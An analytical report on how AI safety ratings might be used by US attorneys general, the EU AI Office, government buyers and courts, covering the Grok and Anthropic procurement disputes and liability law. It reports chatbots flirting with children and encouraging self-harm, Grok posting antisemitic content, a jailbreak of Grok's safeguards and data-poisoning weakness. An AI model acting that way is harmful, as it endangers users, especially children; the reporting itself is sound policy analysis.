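On 25 August 2025, attorneys general from 42 states and two territories, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands, wrote to AI companies to warn them about chatbots that engage in sexual conversations with children. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) announced the letter, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) lists the signatories. Both headlines count the two territories as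 states.

The main evidence was internal Meta documents showing that the company had allowed its AI assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children", some as young as eight. 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies* reported that the letter cites investigations by Reuters and the *Wall Street Journal*. The letter also refers to cases in which other chatbots allegedly encouraged teenagers to commit suicide or murder. The two announcements and 404 Media's article do not mention a safety rating.

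An enforcer has to connect a particular company to illegal conduct, and often has to show what the company knew. The Meta documents were valuable because they recorded a decision. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, said that a company can fix an algorithm that goes astray, but that it is another matter when the people running a company adopt guidelines that authorise grooming. A model test might reveal a chatbot flirting with an adult who poses as a child, but it couldn't show that anyone at the company had approved of this. The letter's closing warning, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it", depends on the company having that knowledge.

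A company-wide grade would have been much less useful because it combines dozens of practices, most of which have nothing to do with children. The AI Safety Index's current-harms domain has nine indicators and counts for one sixth of the total. Even if one of the nine were entirely about children, and a reviewer weighted them equally, it would make up 1/54 of the overall score, or less than 2%. A company could go from an A to an F on that indicator and lose only 0.07 points overall, a drop that an attorney general could not trace to child safety from the overall grade alone.

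Incomplete coverage would also have been a problem. The Tennessee announcement lists 13 recipients, the Illinois announcement 12 and 404 Media 11. Of the 13, the Future of Life Institute grades only Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in its current index. The other eight include Character Technologies, Chai AI, Nomi AI and Replika, which offer companion chatbots. These products may pose more risk to children than a frontier developer's coding assistant, but the institute chooses companies for the capability of their models.

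Journalism can also respond to a leak faster than a rating that appears once or twice a year. Reuters published its investigations in August, and the attorneys general sent their letter the same month. By then, according to 404 Media, two senators had already demanded answers from Meta. A group of senators had also demanded answers after 404 Media reported in April that Meta's user-created chatbots were posing as licensed therapists, and a digital rights organisation had complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

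A rating could still help an attorney general choose which companies to investigate when there is no leak. Reporters tend to look into the largest companies, while a rater that tested every companion chatbot the same way might find that a small company's chatbot behaves worse. The attorney general would then use legal powers to obtain that company's internal records, and any later case would rest on those records rather than the rating.

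### How a rating could reach the EU AI Office

The European Union has more formal ways for outside evidence to reach a regulator. Its AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which by default means models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These providers must assess and reduce the models' risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office supervises them. The Act doesn't make private ratings binding on the Office, but its staff can read them, and Article 89 allows the Office to take the steps needed to monitor compliance.

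Article 90 provides a route through the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Office. The panel can send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. A rating could lead to an alert in four steps:

1. A rater publishes a result about a particular model.
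2. Members of the panel examine the evidence and find that it gives them reason to suspect such a risk.
3. The panel sends an alert that identifies the provider and sets out the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.
4. The Commission informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and decides whether to use its powers, such as requesting documents or testing the model.

Model ratings meet the requirement for facts and reasons better than company grades do. The Office couldn't tell from an F for xAI which model is dangerous or why. FAR.AI found that it could defeat the safeguards of Grok 4.5 for under $300. This finding concerns one model and one weakness, and the panel could ask for the attack records and try to reproduce the result. The panel would still have to show that the weakness creates a risk at EU level, for example because the model gives real help with weapons once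 its safeguards fail.

Alerts can also bring in models that fall below the computing threshold. The California Report, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that the Act lets the regulator consider other measures, such as the size of the training data, results on capability tests and whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. Safety grades are a poor guide to any of these. A very capable model could meet the conditions even if its safeguards are excellent, and a model with few capabilities and weak safeguards might get a terrible safety score without meeting them.

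Article 89 also gives a right of complaint to downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on someone else's general-purpose model. Raters don't have this right unless they also build such systems. Suppose a Dutch company sells a homework tutor that runs on another company's model, and it believes the developer has neglected its duty to test for serious risks. Its complaint would have to name the developer, describe the facts, and explain which provisions it thinks the developer broke and why. The company could attach evidence from a rating, along with any evidence it had gathered itself to check the rater's findings.

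Here again, the indicators would be more useful than the grade, because a D isn't an infringement of any provision. But a developer marked "Not Mentioned" under testing may have tested its model without publishing the results, so the AI Office would still have to request the records. In either route, a rating could at most be a reason to open an inquiry, because the Commission would have to make its own findings before ordering a company to do anything.

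A downstream provider also has commercial reasons to keep quiet. The homework company depends on the developer for its product and may fear losing access or good terms, especially if moving to another model would be expensive. Panel members don't face this commercial pressure, but they must persuade their colleagues that the evidence is strong enough for an alert.

Under the Act, the Commission could enforce the duties on general-purpose models only from 2 August 2026, so both routes are new. No use of either route has been confirmed. Articles 89 and 90 don't require the AI Office to publish the complaints and alerts it receives, and a rater might never learn that its work had prompted one.

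## Ratings in government purchasing

A government buyer has more freedom than a regulator, because it can turn down a product without proving that the supplier broke the law. It still has to follow purchasing rules, and a supplier that loses a contract may demand an explanation or sue.

### Where a grade can enter a purchase

A grade can affect who is eligible to bid, how the buyer scores the bids, what the contract requires, or whether the buyer reviews the product after the award. A minimum grade for eligibility has the largest effect, since a supplier below it can't compete. Awarding points for safety keeps every supplier in the competition, but may change the result very little.

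Suppose a ministry awards 20 of 100 points for safety, in proportion to a company's score in the AI Safety Index, which has a maximum of 4.0. It awards another 30 points for price, giving the cheapest bid all 30 and dearer bids proportionally fewer. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI would then be worth

20 × (0.38 ÷ 4.0) = 1.9 points

If the bids were otherwise equal, OpenAI could offset that lead by charging about 6% less. A ministry that wanted safety to decide more than close contests would have to give safety more weight or set a minimum safety rating.

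A contract can be more specific and require, for example, that a single jailbreak attempt have less than a 3% chance of getting help with chemical weapons, and that this stay true after every update. The contract should also name the test version, so that a later version with harder prompts can't put the supplier in breach when the model hasn't changed.

After awarding a contract, a buyer could retest the product if its grade falls. This may be the easiest use of ratings to defend, because the buyer would rely on its own test results when deciding whether to stop using the product.

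### What purchasing rules allow

US federal agencies work under two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and manage. M-25-21 covers their use of AI, and M-25-22 covers their purchases of it. In *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, J.B. Branch of Public Citizen argues that OMB's guidance requires agencies to assess risks before they deploy a system, keep evaluating it, and stop using it if new evidence reveals risks they can't adequately reduce. This is an advocate's reading, but if it is right, a bad rating could count as new evidence.

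The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for the whole federal government. GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2025) describes how the agency would apply the memoranda. Its AI governing board plans to consult outside experts, who may come from universities, think tanks, industry and civil society groups, so the board could consult a rater. The plan's passage on consultation does not name any rater or specify how much weight the board must give outside opinions.

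European Union law is more specific about outside assessments, although it doesn't mention AI ratings. Article 43 of the 2014 public procurement directive lets a buyer require a label from an outside body as proof that a product has certain characteristics. The label's criteria must be objectively verifiable and relate to what the buyer is purchasing. The body must set them through an open procedure that the supplier doesn't control, and the buyer must accept equivalent labels. The directive's preamble also rules out requirements about a supplier's general corporate policy.

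An overall grade from the AI Safety Index would probably not meet these conditions, because it covers matters such as whistleblowing that have little to do with a particular product, and because the reviewers choose their own weights. A pass mark on a fixed test of the model would be more likely to meet them, provided the buyer accepted equivalent tests from other raters.

### How Grok got onto the federal price list

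GSA ran its own safety tests on xAI's models. In August 2025 Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, described the method in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. GSA approves "families" of models if they pass its sets of tests. Its coders test a model first without a system prompt (the standing instructions that tell a chatbot how to behave), then with an ordinary one, and finally with one meant to bring out bad behaviour. Whitman said GSA would take the results for Grok 3 and Grok 4 to a safety board and ask whether the models met its standards.

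GSA had a particular reason to test the chatbot Grok, which had posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler messages on the social network X in July, apparently after someone added an instruction to its system prompt not to "shy away" from certain claims. In August GSA signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and launched USAi, a platform where federal staff can try different models, but left Grok out of both. According to FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*, two people had told Wired they believed GSA dropped a planned xAI deal because of the messages. GSA replied that it treated all companies equally and that leaving a model out wasn't a final decision.

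The White House then seems to have intervened. Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* describes emails from late August that Wired obtained. In one, Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing branch, told staff that Grok "needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH". The schedule is GSA's list of products that agencies can buy at negotiated prices.

In late September GSA announced an agreement with xAI. Each agency could use Grok 4 for $0.42 until March 2027, and xAI would provide engineers to help install it. GSA justified the deal by citing the need for efficient government and President Trump's promise to win the global AI race.

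### What GSA's tests concluded

The two main accounts differ. When GSA announced the agreement, an unnamed GSA official gave a favourable account in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. The official said GSA's AI safety team had tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 for bias and tried to reproduce the July messages. The team gave its results to the office of the chief data officer, which decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the team's guidelines.

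Five months later, *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026), in The Wall Street Journal, described a report that a GSA team had sent to senior officials. The report found that Grok's failures showed "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" and weren't limited to unusual cases. People familiar with the matter said that GSA had kept Grok off USAi largely because of safety concerns, even after officials were told to put xAI's logo on the site. Gruenbaum replied that GSA had followed its procedures and would keep Grok on the schedule.

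Both accounts could be true. GSA tested models with and without protective instructions, so Grok 4 may have behaved acceptably with them and badly without them. The two accounts may also concern different versions of Grok. The evidence best supports the conclusion that GSA's testers found serious weaknesses in Grok without these instructions, and that GSA's managers decided agencies could buy it anyway. It doesn't show that Grok simply passed or failed.

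An agency deciding whether to buy Grok would need to know the conditions of the approval. If the approval depended on a protective system prompt, an agency that wrote its own prompt might be using Grok in a way that GSA's testers had found unsafe.

It is also unclear who made the decision. Whitman had mentioned a safety board and the official mentioned the chief data officer's office, but GSA's compliance plan assigns decisions to a board of senior managers called the EDGE Board. The plan places the safety team under that board, which is under GSA's administrator and includes the head of the purchasing branch or a deputy. The testers could therefore advise against a purchase, but several people above them could approve it.

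Gruenbaum's email shows that the White House could influence the decision too. He sent it about a month before the official described the test results, when the tests may not have been finished, so it doesn't prove that anyone overruled a bad result.

### Grok in classified systems

The Pentagon went further than GSA. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would soon run on the department's networks. Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026) reported that Malaysia and Indonesia had just blocked Grok because it was generating sexualised images of people without their consent. In February, xAI agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude had been the only model available there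 until then.

Officials had been raising concerns about Grok for more than a year. The Wall Street Journal reported that the National Security Agency had reviewed several models in November 2024 and found security problems in Grok that it didn't find in others, including Claude. Under President Biden, the Pentagon's AI office had declined to pursue Grok, partly because xAI hadn't tried hard enough to find weaknesses by attacking its own model. Recent government testing suggested that Grok was more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which someone plants false or biased data to corrupt a system. Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, had sent his superiors memos about Grok's safety. He resigned in February, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought.

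The Pentagon had practical reasons to want Grok. It was in a dispute with Anthropic and might soon need to replace Claude, and xAI had agreed to let the military use its model for all lawful purposes. Officials also found Grok good at playing an enemy in war games. But Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told the Journal that he didn't think Grok and Claude performed equally well across everything the military needed.

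In March, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask what testing the Pentagon had done and how it had dealt with the concerns of GSA and the National Security Agency. She relied on news reports about the agencies' reviews and Grok's output. She mentioned no safety rating, although she was looking for evidence against xAI.

### The order against Anthropic

In late February 2026, the same week the press reported the warnings about Grok, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The AI Safety Index edition current at the time gave its highest grade to Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic has since taken first place alone. GSA removed Anthropic from USAi and the schedule, and its administrator, Edward Forst, said GSA rejected attempts to "politicize" national security work.

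The dispute was about who decides how the military may use a model. Anthropic refused to drop its limits because it feared the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. Hegseth responded on 3 March by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which let the Pentagon exclude its products from defence contracts.

The government's main argument was that Claude might not work when the military needed it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the government cited an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions, and a statement by Anthropic that a possible military operation would break Claude's terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Anthropic replied that it had no hostile intent and that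 the government was punishing it for speaking publicly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals.

Two courts reached different results because the laws define the risk differently:

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
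| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Latest known status | Permanently blocked | In force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

The California judge called the first designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The appeals court found that the second resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, not from its public advocacy. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain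 risk*). The dissenting judge thought that the law used for the second designation also required malicious intent.

The surviving designation covers only Defense Department contracts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the California injunction also covers related enforcement by agencies, and that contractors must remove Anthropic's products only when a Defense Department contracting officer tells them to in writing. On 18 November the government opposed a request for rehearing, which was still undecided two days later. Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant the request. It is unconfirmed whether GSA has put Anthropic back on the schedule.

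The case shows that buyers and the publishers of practice ratings can disagree about what counts as safe. The AI Safety Index has included an indicator on military use since the summer, so a company that limits such use might get a better grade, but the Pentagon treated the same limits as a reason to stop buying. Some model ratings also give a model credit for refusing a dangerous request, while a military user may see the refusal as a malfunction. A buyer should therefore check whether it agrees with the rater's criteria before it adopts the grade.

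### Safety against price, mission and politics

Price can't explain much in either case. OpenAI and Anthropic each charged agencies $1 a year, or about $1.50 over the 18 months for which xAI charged $0.42. If 100 agencies had chosen Grok over Claude, they would have saved about $108 in total. The low prices may matter more later, because the agreement offers agencies an upgrade to subscriptions with more features and higher usage limits. An agency whose staff depend on a cheap model may be reluctant to switch when it has to pay more.

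In February, Anthropic and OpenAI had the same letter grade from the AI Safety Index and offered agencies the same price, but Trump's order applied only to Anthropic. Neither the grade nor the price can explain that difference. The disputed contract term and political hostility could each explain it, and the two courts disagreed about how much each mattered. For Grok, the email about the White House is evidence of political pressure, while the Pentagon's need for a replacement is evidence that the mission mattered.

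Safety evidence influenced some decisions. GSA's concerns kept Grok off USAi for months, and the National Security Agency's review discouraged parts of the Pentagon from using it. But the warnings didn't prevent GSA from selling Grok to agencies or the Pentagon from approving it for classified work. In these cases, the government's own tests seem to have mattered most where staff could act on them without a political appointee's decision. An outside rating would probably have influenced senior officials even less, since they could dismiss it more easily than a warning from their own experts.

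These two cases can't show how often buyers use safety ratings, because they were chosen for making the news. Both were controversial and involved famous companies, national security and the president. A city that buys a chatbot to answer questions about parking permits faces little of that political pressure. A researcher could estimate how common ratings are by reading a random sample of tenders for AI products. If none of 200 tenders mentioned a rating, the share of all such tenders that mention one would probably be below about 1.5%.

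The cases also cannot show that the government would have chosen better by following the grades. That would require evidence that agencies using Claude had fewer or smaller safety problems than agencies using Grok for similar work.

### Why buyers may prefer model ratings

GSA approves families of models rather than companies. A buyer that does the same can use a model rating more directly than a company grade. It can also repeat a model test before signing the contract and show the results to a supplier that complains, which it couldn't do with a panel's confidential grades.

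Some raters design their ratings with buyers in mind. Artificial Analysis, for example, wants its Safety Index to help "users and decision-makers" choose models. It developed the list of risks behind the index with support from companies such as Cisco, CrowdStrike and NetApp, and its industry partners identified the harms that concerned them most. Firms with similar concerns may find the index more relevant than one designed by academics. But the partners' help in designing the index isn't evidence that they use it to decide what to buy. Some of them also sell AI models, so a buyer should check whether the choice of tests favours their products.

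A school district choosing a homework assistant has to worry about what the product might say to a 12-year-old, and probably has nobody who can run thousands of test conversations. Common Sense Media's assessments suit districts because they cover products that children use, though the group also campaigns for child-safety laws. The district could use an assessment to draw up a shortlist, then have teachers try the version it would install, with the school's own settings. If a tender or the school board's minutes named the assessment, that would be good evidence that it affected the purchase.

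A government office may access a model differently from the rater. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services, while Whitman said GSA uses the cloud platforms of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, within its own infrastructure. The filters and settings may differ, so the same model could refuse a request in the rater's test and answer it in a government office. An agency without its own testers could ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates AI models, to help, but the agency would still have to test the model in the setup its staff will use.

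Practice ratings are more useful for risks that arise after the purchase. A buyer can't learn from a model test whether the supplier will report incidents, give notice before it changes the model or keep its promises about safeguards. The Pentagon judged Anthropic partly on what the company might do later, including through updates to Claude. A buyer with similar worries could use the relevant indicators in a practice rating to decide which promises to write into the contract, so that it has a legal remedy if the supplier breaks them.

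## Ratings in court

Before a jury can hear about a rating, the judge has to decide whether the rules of evidence allow it. US federal courts apply the Federal Rules of Evidence. State courts, where families have brought many of the suits over chatbots, have their own rules, most of which are similar to the federal ones.

### What a rating could prove

A plaintiff suing for negligence has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. In a product-liability case, the plaintiff usually has to show that the product was defectively designed or lacked a proper warning.

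A rating could help prove that a company knew of a weakness. Mistral, for example, responded to its F in the press, so it could hardly deny that it had seen the grade. A rating could also show that a safer practice was feasible. The AI Safety Index records OpenAI's tests for biological and chemical risks, so a developer that ran none would have trouble arguing that such tests were impossible. A rating that covers most of an industry could also show what companies customarily do.

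The best-known American case on industry custom arose in March 1928, when the tugs Montrose and Hooper were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York and a gale sank a barge from each tow. The weather bureau had broadcast warnings, but the tugs' masters didn't hear them because their personal radio sets were out of order. The tugs' owner hadn't supplied any sets, and only one towing line did. Judge Learned Hand's 1932 opinion, reproduced in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, held the tugs responsible anyway. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but he wrote that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a new device, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

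The case was easier than that sentence suggests. Some tugs had radios and others didn't, so the owner had no real custom to point to, and a set was cheap and fairly reliable. Later courts have treated custom as evidence that can be overcome. The rulings Go Syfert lists include a 1995 Illinois decision that following custom is a sign of due care but doesn't settle the matter, and a 1996 federal appeals decision that warned against finding without good reason that a whole industry had lagged.

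Some developers in the AI Safety Index publish tests for dangerous capabilities and others don't, much as some tugboats carried radios in 1928 and others didn't. A developer that published none could not easily defend itself by citing industry custom. Anthropic has the highest grade, but it could not win a case just by proving that. A good grade is at most evidence of care, whereas some bills would give audited developers legal protection.

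Hand also asked whether a radio would have made any difference. Four other tows had taken shelter after the morning forecast, and the Montrose's master admitted that he would have done the same if he had heard the evening forecast. A plaintiff suing an AI developer must similarly prove that a missing test would have revealed the danger and that a careful company would then have changed or delayed the model, and a grade can't prove either.

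### Offering an F to a jury

Suppose that in October 2026 an attacker uses Company X's model to write malicious software that shuts down a hospital's computers. The hospital has to postpone Ruth Marsh's operation, and she suffers a lasting injury. She sues Company X for negligence. As evidence, her lawyer offers the F for risk assessment that the company got in July on the Ashby Scorecard, a hypothetical rating that works like the AI Safety Index.

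The first obstacle is relevance. Under Rule 401, evidence has to make a fact that matters in the case more or less likely. This standard is easy to meet, but an F for risk assessment may reflect poor testing for biological weapons, which has nothing to do with Marsh's injury. The Ashby reviewers didn't score the indicators separately, so she can't show how much the hacking tests affected the grade. The reviewers may also have looked at an older model than the one the attacker used. Marsh would do better to offer the scorecard's entry on hacking tests for the right model. If a chatbot had encouraged her to harm herself, the F would be even less relevant.

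The hearsay rule is harder to overcome. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. The F is the reviewers' statement that Company X assesses risks badly, and the company's lawyers can't cross-examine the reviewers if Marsh offers only the grade. She could call a reviewer as a witness, but that reviewer could explain only one of the grades behind the average. She could also hire an expert, because Rule 703 lets experts base an opinion on inadmissible evidence if other experts in the field would reasonably rely on it. The expert would still need to form an independent opinion and could not simply repeat the F.

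Company X's own words are easier to use, because the rules don't treat a party's statements as hearsay when its opponent offers them. If the company told the rater in a survey that it never tests for hacking ability, Marsh could offer that answer against it, provided she could prove it was genuine. The survey could be more useful to her than the grade. This gives company lawyers a reason to advise against answering surveys.

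The hearsay rule doesn't apply if Marsh offers the F only to show that Company X had received a warning. Marsh would need to show that the company saw the reviewers' criticism before October, which an email from the rater could prove, but the criticism wouldn't have to be correct. The judge would tell the jury to consider the F only as evidence of what the company knew, and Marsh would have to prove the poor testing some other way. A general F is also a vague warning, and the developer would learn far more about what to fix from a test of one model's safeguards, such as FAR.AI's.

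### Reliability and prejudice

If Marsh wants the jury to accept the F as true, she is offering expert opinion and has to satisfy Rule 702. She must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that the expert applied reliably. Judges often ask whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong and whether other experts accept it.

A grade from the AI Safety Index would face serious objections in court, because outsiders can't check the reviewers' weights or how much they agreed. If a similar panel graded Company X, the company's lawyers would ask why one reviewer gave it a D and another an F. Test results for a particular model would probably do better. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts to get hacking help from Company X's model and succeeds 57 times. The success rate is 5.7%, plus or minus about 1.4 percentage points, and the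 company's own expert can repeat the test with the same prompts.

Rule 403 lets a judge exclude even reliable evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. A letter grade carries this danger because people learn at school that an F means failure. In a case about hospital grades, Jonah Berger, a marketing professor, told the federal court for the Southern District of Florida (2026) that people use letters and colours to interpret information they can't easily assess themselves. The judge thought consumers would probably take an F to mean a total failure to meet minimum standards.

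Jurors could make the same assumption about Company X, although a rater may set its standard well above what the law requires. A judge could let them see the entry on hacking tests but not the letter grade. That would give Marsh most of what is useful in the rating.

Rule 407 limits the use, as evidence, of improvements that a company makes after a bad grade. For example, someone harmed by an early OpenAI model probably couldn't use the mental-health tests that the company introduced later to prove that it had been negligent. But if OpenAI claimed that the tests hadn't been feasible earlier, the plaintiff could use them to rebut that claim. The rule exists so that companies don't avoid improving their products for fear of lawsuits.

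### Government evaluations

Marsh could more easily use an evaluation by a public agency. In civil cases, Rule 803(8) makes an exception to the hearsay rule for factual findings from a legally authorised government investigation, unless the other side shows that the report is untrustworthy. The Supreme Court held in Beech Aircraft v. Rainey (1988) that such findings can include opinions and conclusions. The exception is based on the assumption that officials do their duty carefully and have no stake in the lawsuit.

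If the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that Company X's model could write working malicious software, the jury could therefore read the report without hearing from the people who wrote it. Company X could object that the center tested the model by agreement with the developer rather than as part of an investigation, or that the report was only a draft. It could also argue again that the report is irrelevant or prejudicial, since the exception removes only the hearsay objection.

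A newspaper's description of an agency report is hearsay, so someone suing xAI over Grok would need the General Services Administration's safety report itself, not The Wall Street Journal's account of it. xAI might then argue that the report contained staff advice that the agency had never adopted as a finding.

### Allegations and rulings in AI cases

The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death suits against companies including OpenAI and Google, in which plaintiffs claim that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. There is no confirmed use of a safety rating in those suits, in states' suits against chatbot makers, or in Musk v. OpenAI, Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit mission. This finding is only weak evidence that nobody has used one, because it is not based on a full search of the complaints, rulings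 and expert reports, and courts seal some filings.

AI safety ratings are likely to appear in few court cases. A family suing over a suicide can often use the victim's conversations with the chatbot, which show what the product did in that case. A state can demand internal documents. Musk's case is mainly about what OpenAI promised and whether it kept those promises, and a grade for safety practices has little to do with either.

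If a rating does turn up in a case, its importance depends on where it appears:

| Document that names the rating | What this shows | Level of use by the court |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The plaintiff's lawyers found the rating useful | None |
| Expert report | One side's expert used it | None |
| Ruling on a motion to dismiss | The judge repeated an allegation while assuming it was true | Mentioned |
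| Ruling that admits the rating | The jury may consider it | Unknown until the verdict, and often afterwards |
| Jury verdict without reasons | The jury reached a result | Unknown |
| Judge's findings after a trial | The judge gave it as a reason for the decision | Relied on as evidence |

The ruling on a motion to dismiss is the easiest to misread. At that stage, a US judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decide whether they would justify a lawsuit. A headline could report that a judge cited a company's F rating when the judge had only summarised the complaint.

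### The new European rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products generally stay under the 1985 directive, so someone harmed in 2027 by a model released in November 2026 would normally have to sue under the old rules, unless the developer had substantially modified the model since.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as some damage to property and data. The injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link, but doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. A rating that shows only what the company knew is therefore less useful here than in an American negligence case.

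Under Article 7 of the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning, cybersecurity requirements, the needs of its intended users, and recalls or other interventions by authorities. The directive doesn't list private ratings, but "all circumstances" is broad enough to include them. National law governs what evidence a court may hear, and judges in many European countries have more freedom than American judges to consider written evidence and decide how much weight to give it.

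A better grade for a competitor wouldn't prove a defect, because Article 7 also says that a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. A rating may have more effect on what the developer has to disclose. Suppose a teenager in Lyon develops a medically recognised illness after months of conversations with a companion chatbot. Her family has records of the conversations and a published test in which the same version of the chatbot encouraged self-harm. If a court finds that this evidence makes the claim plausible, Article 9 lets it order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, such as its own test results. If the developer refuses, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, though the developer can try to rebut that presumption.

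Article 10 also helps people who would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link because a product is technically complex. They can get a presumption by showing that the defect or link is likely. A test of the right version could help show a likely defect, but an overall grade seldom would. Breaking a mandatory safety requirement can also lead to a presumption of a defect, but a rater's pass mark isn't a legal requirement.

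Developers can sometimes escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. An already published test that could detect the defect would make this defence much harder. Some member states may limit the defence, so the same evidence could matter more in one country than another.

### When the rated company sues

A company that dislikes its rating can sue the rater. In 2001 ARG/US, a company that sells safety ratings of charter airlines, gave its lowest rating, "Does Not Qualify", to Aviation Charter. The next year Senator Paul Wellstone and seven other people died in the crash of an Aviation Charter plane, and the Minneapolis *Star Tribune* reported the rating. Aviation Charter sued ARG/US for defamation, claiming that the rating system was fundamentally flawed.

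In *Aviation Charter, Inc. v. Aviation Research Group/US* (Wollman, 2005), a federal appeals court rejected an airline's defamation claim over its safety rating. The court wrote that a statement can be defamatory only if it can be proved false. ARG/US, which issued the rating, had used real records of accidents and violations, but it also chose which ones mattered, judged their seriousness and defined safety by its own method. Its conclusion was therefore a subjective assessment, which the First Amendment protects.

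ARG/US also wrongly told the newspaper that the airline had drawn 15 enforcement actions, when most were less serious administrative actions. Wollman excused the error because the article's next sentence explained that most of the violations were minor or administrative, and because the article contained much worse news about the airline, including the pilot's fraud conviction.

The airline's claim under the Lanham Act, the federal law on false advertising, failed because ARG/US didn't compete with it. Raters shouldn't rely too much on that part of the decision, because the Supreme Court held in Lexmark v. Static Control (2014) that a plaintiff doesn't have to be a direct competitor to sue for false advertising. A rater that also sells security products to AI companies should be especially careful about using a bad grade in its marketing.

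The AI Safety Index lets its reviewers choose their own weights. This would help the Future of Life Institute defend a grade as opinion in a defamation suit, but it would also make the grade harder to use as evidence under Rule 702. A grade from a fixed formula is harder to defend as opinion but easier to use as evidence, because a mistake in arithmetic is easier to prove.

### The Florida hospitals and the Leapfrog Group

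Five Florida hospitals, all owned by Tenet Healthcare, had more success with a different kind of claim against the Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that grades US hospitals from A to F for safety. Leapfrog uses 22 measures, some from government data and others from its own voluntary survey. The hospitals had stopped answering the survey during the Covid-19 pandemic.

When a hospital didn't answer its survey, Leapfrog filled in the hospital's scores on four measures: computerised ordering of medicines, bar codes for medicines, intensive-care staffing and hand hygiene. It had used the average of similar hospitals for three of these if it had no recent score. In autumn 2024 it began using the lowest score any participating hospital had received on the measure. It also dropped three other survey measures for these hospitals, which raised the weight of the four from 24% to 31% of the grade.

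The five hospitals got 15, 25, 5 and 15 points out of 100 on the four measures, a total of 60 out of 400. They had scored 370 when they last took part, in 2021, and participating hospitals averaged 362 in spring 2025. No participating hospital had the lowest score on all four. At least four of the five hospitals got a lower overall grade after the change.

The hospitals sued in April 2025 under Florida's law against unfair and deceptive trade practices. Bloomberg Law's *Trial Ordered in Florida Hospitals, Ratings Watchdog Suit* (2026) reported that Judge Donald Middlebrooks found too many factual disputes to decide the case without a trial. In March 2026, after the trial, he ruled for the hospitals.

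The Southern District of Florida ruling criticised both the method and the way Leapfrog described it. Leapfrog's website said the grade reflected a hospital's safety, not whether it had completed the survey. According to testimony, readers needed 23 clicks to find the footnote explaining that Leapfrog had assigned a score, and only about 3% of visitors to the five hospitals' pages opened the full description of the method. The website also called the method peer-reviewed, which the judge found was untrue.

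Internal emails made Leapfrog's position worse. Patrick Romano, a member of its expert panel, had called the change a "backdoor approach to penalizing nonparticipation". Leapfrog argued that hospitals with poor safety records were less likely to respond. The judge found that it had done no analysis to support this, and that the work of responding was enough to explain why hospitals declined.

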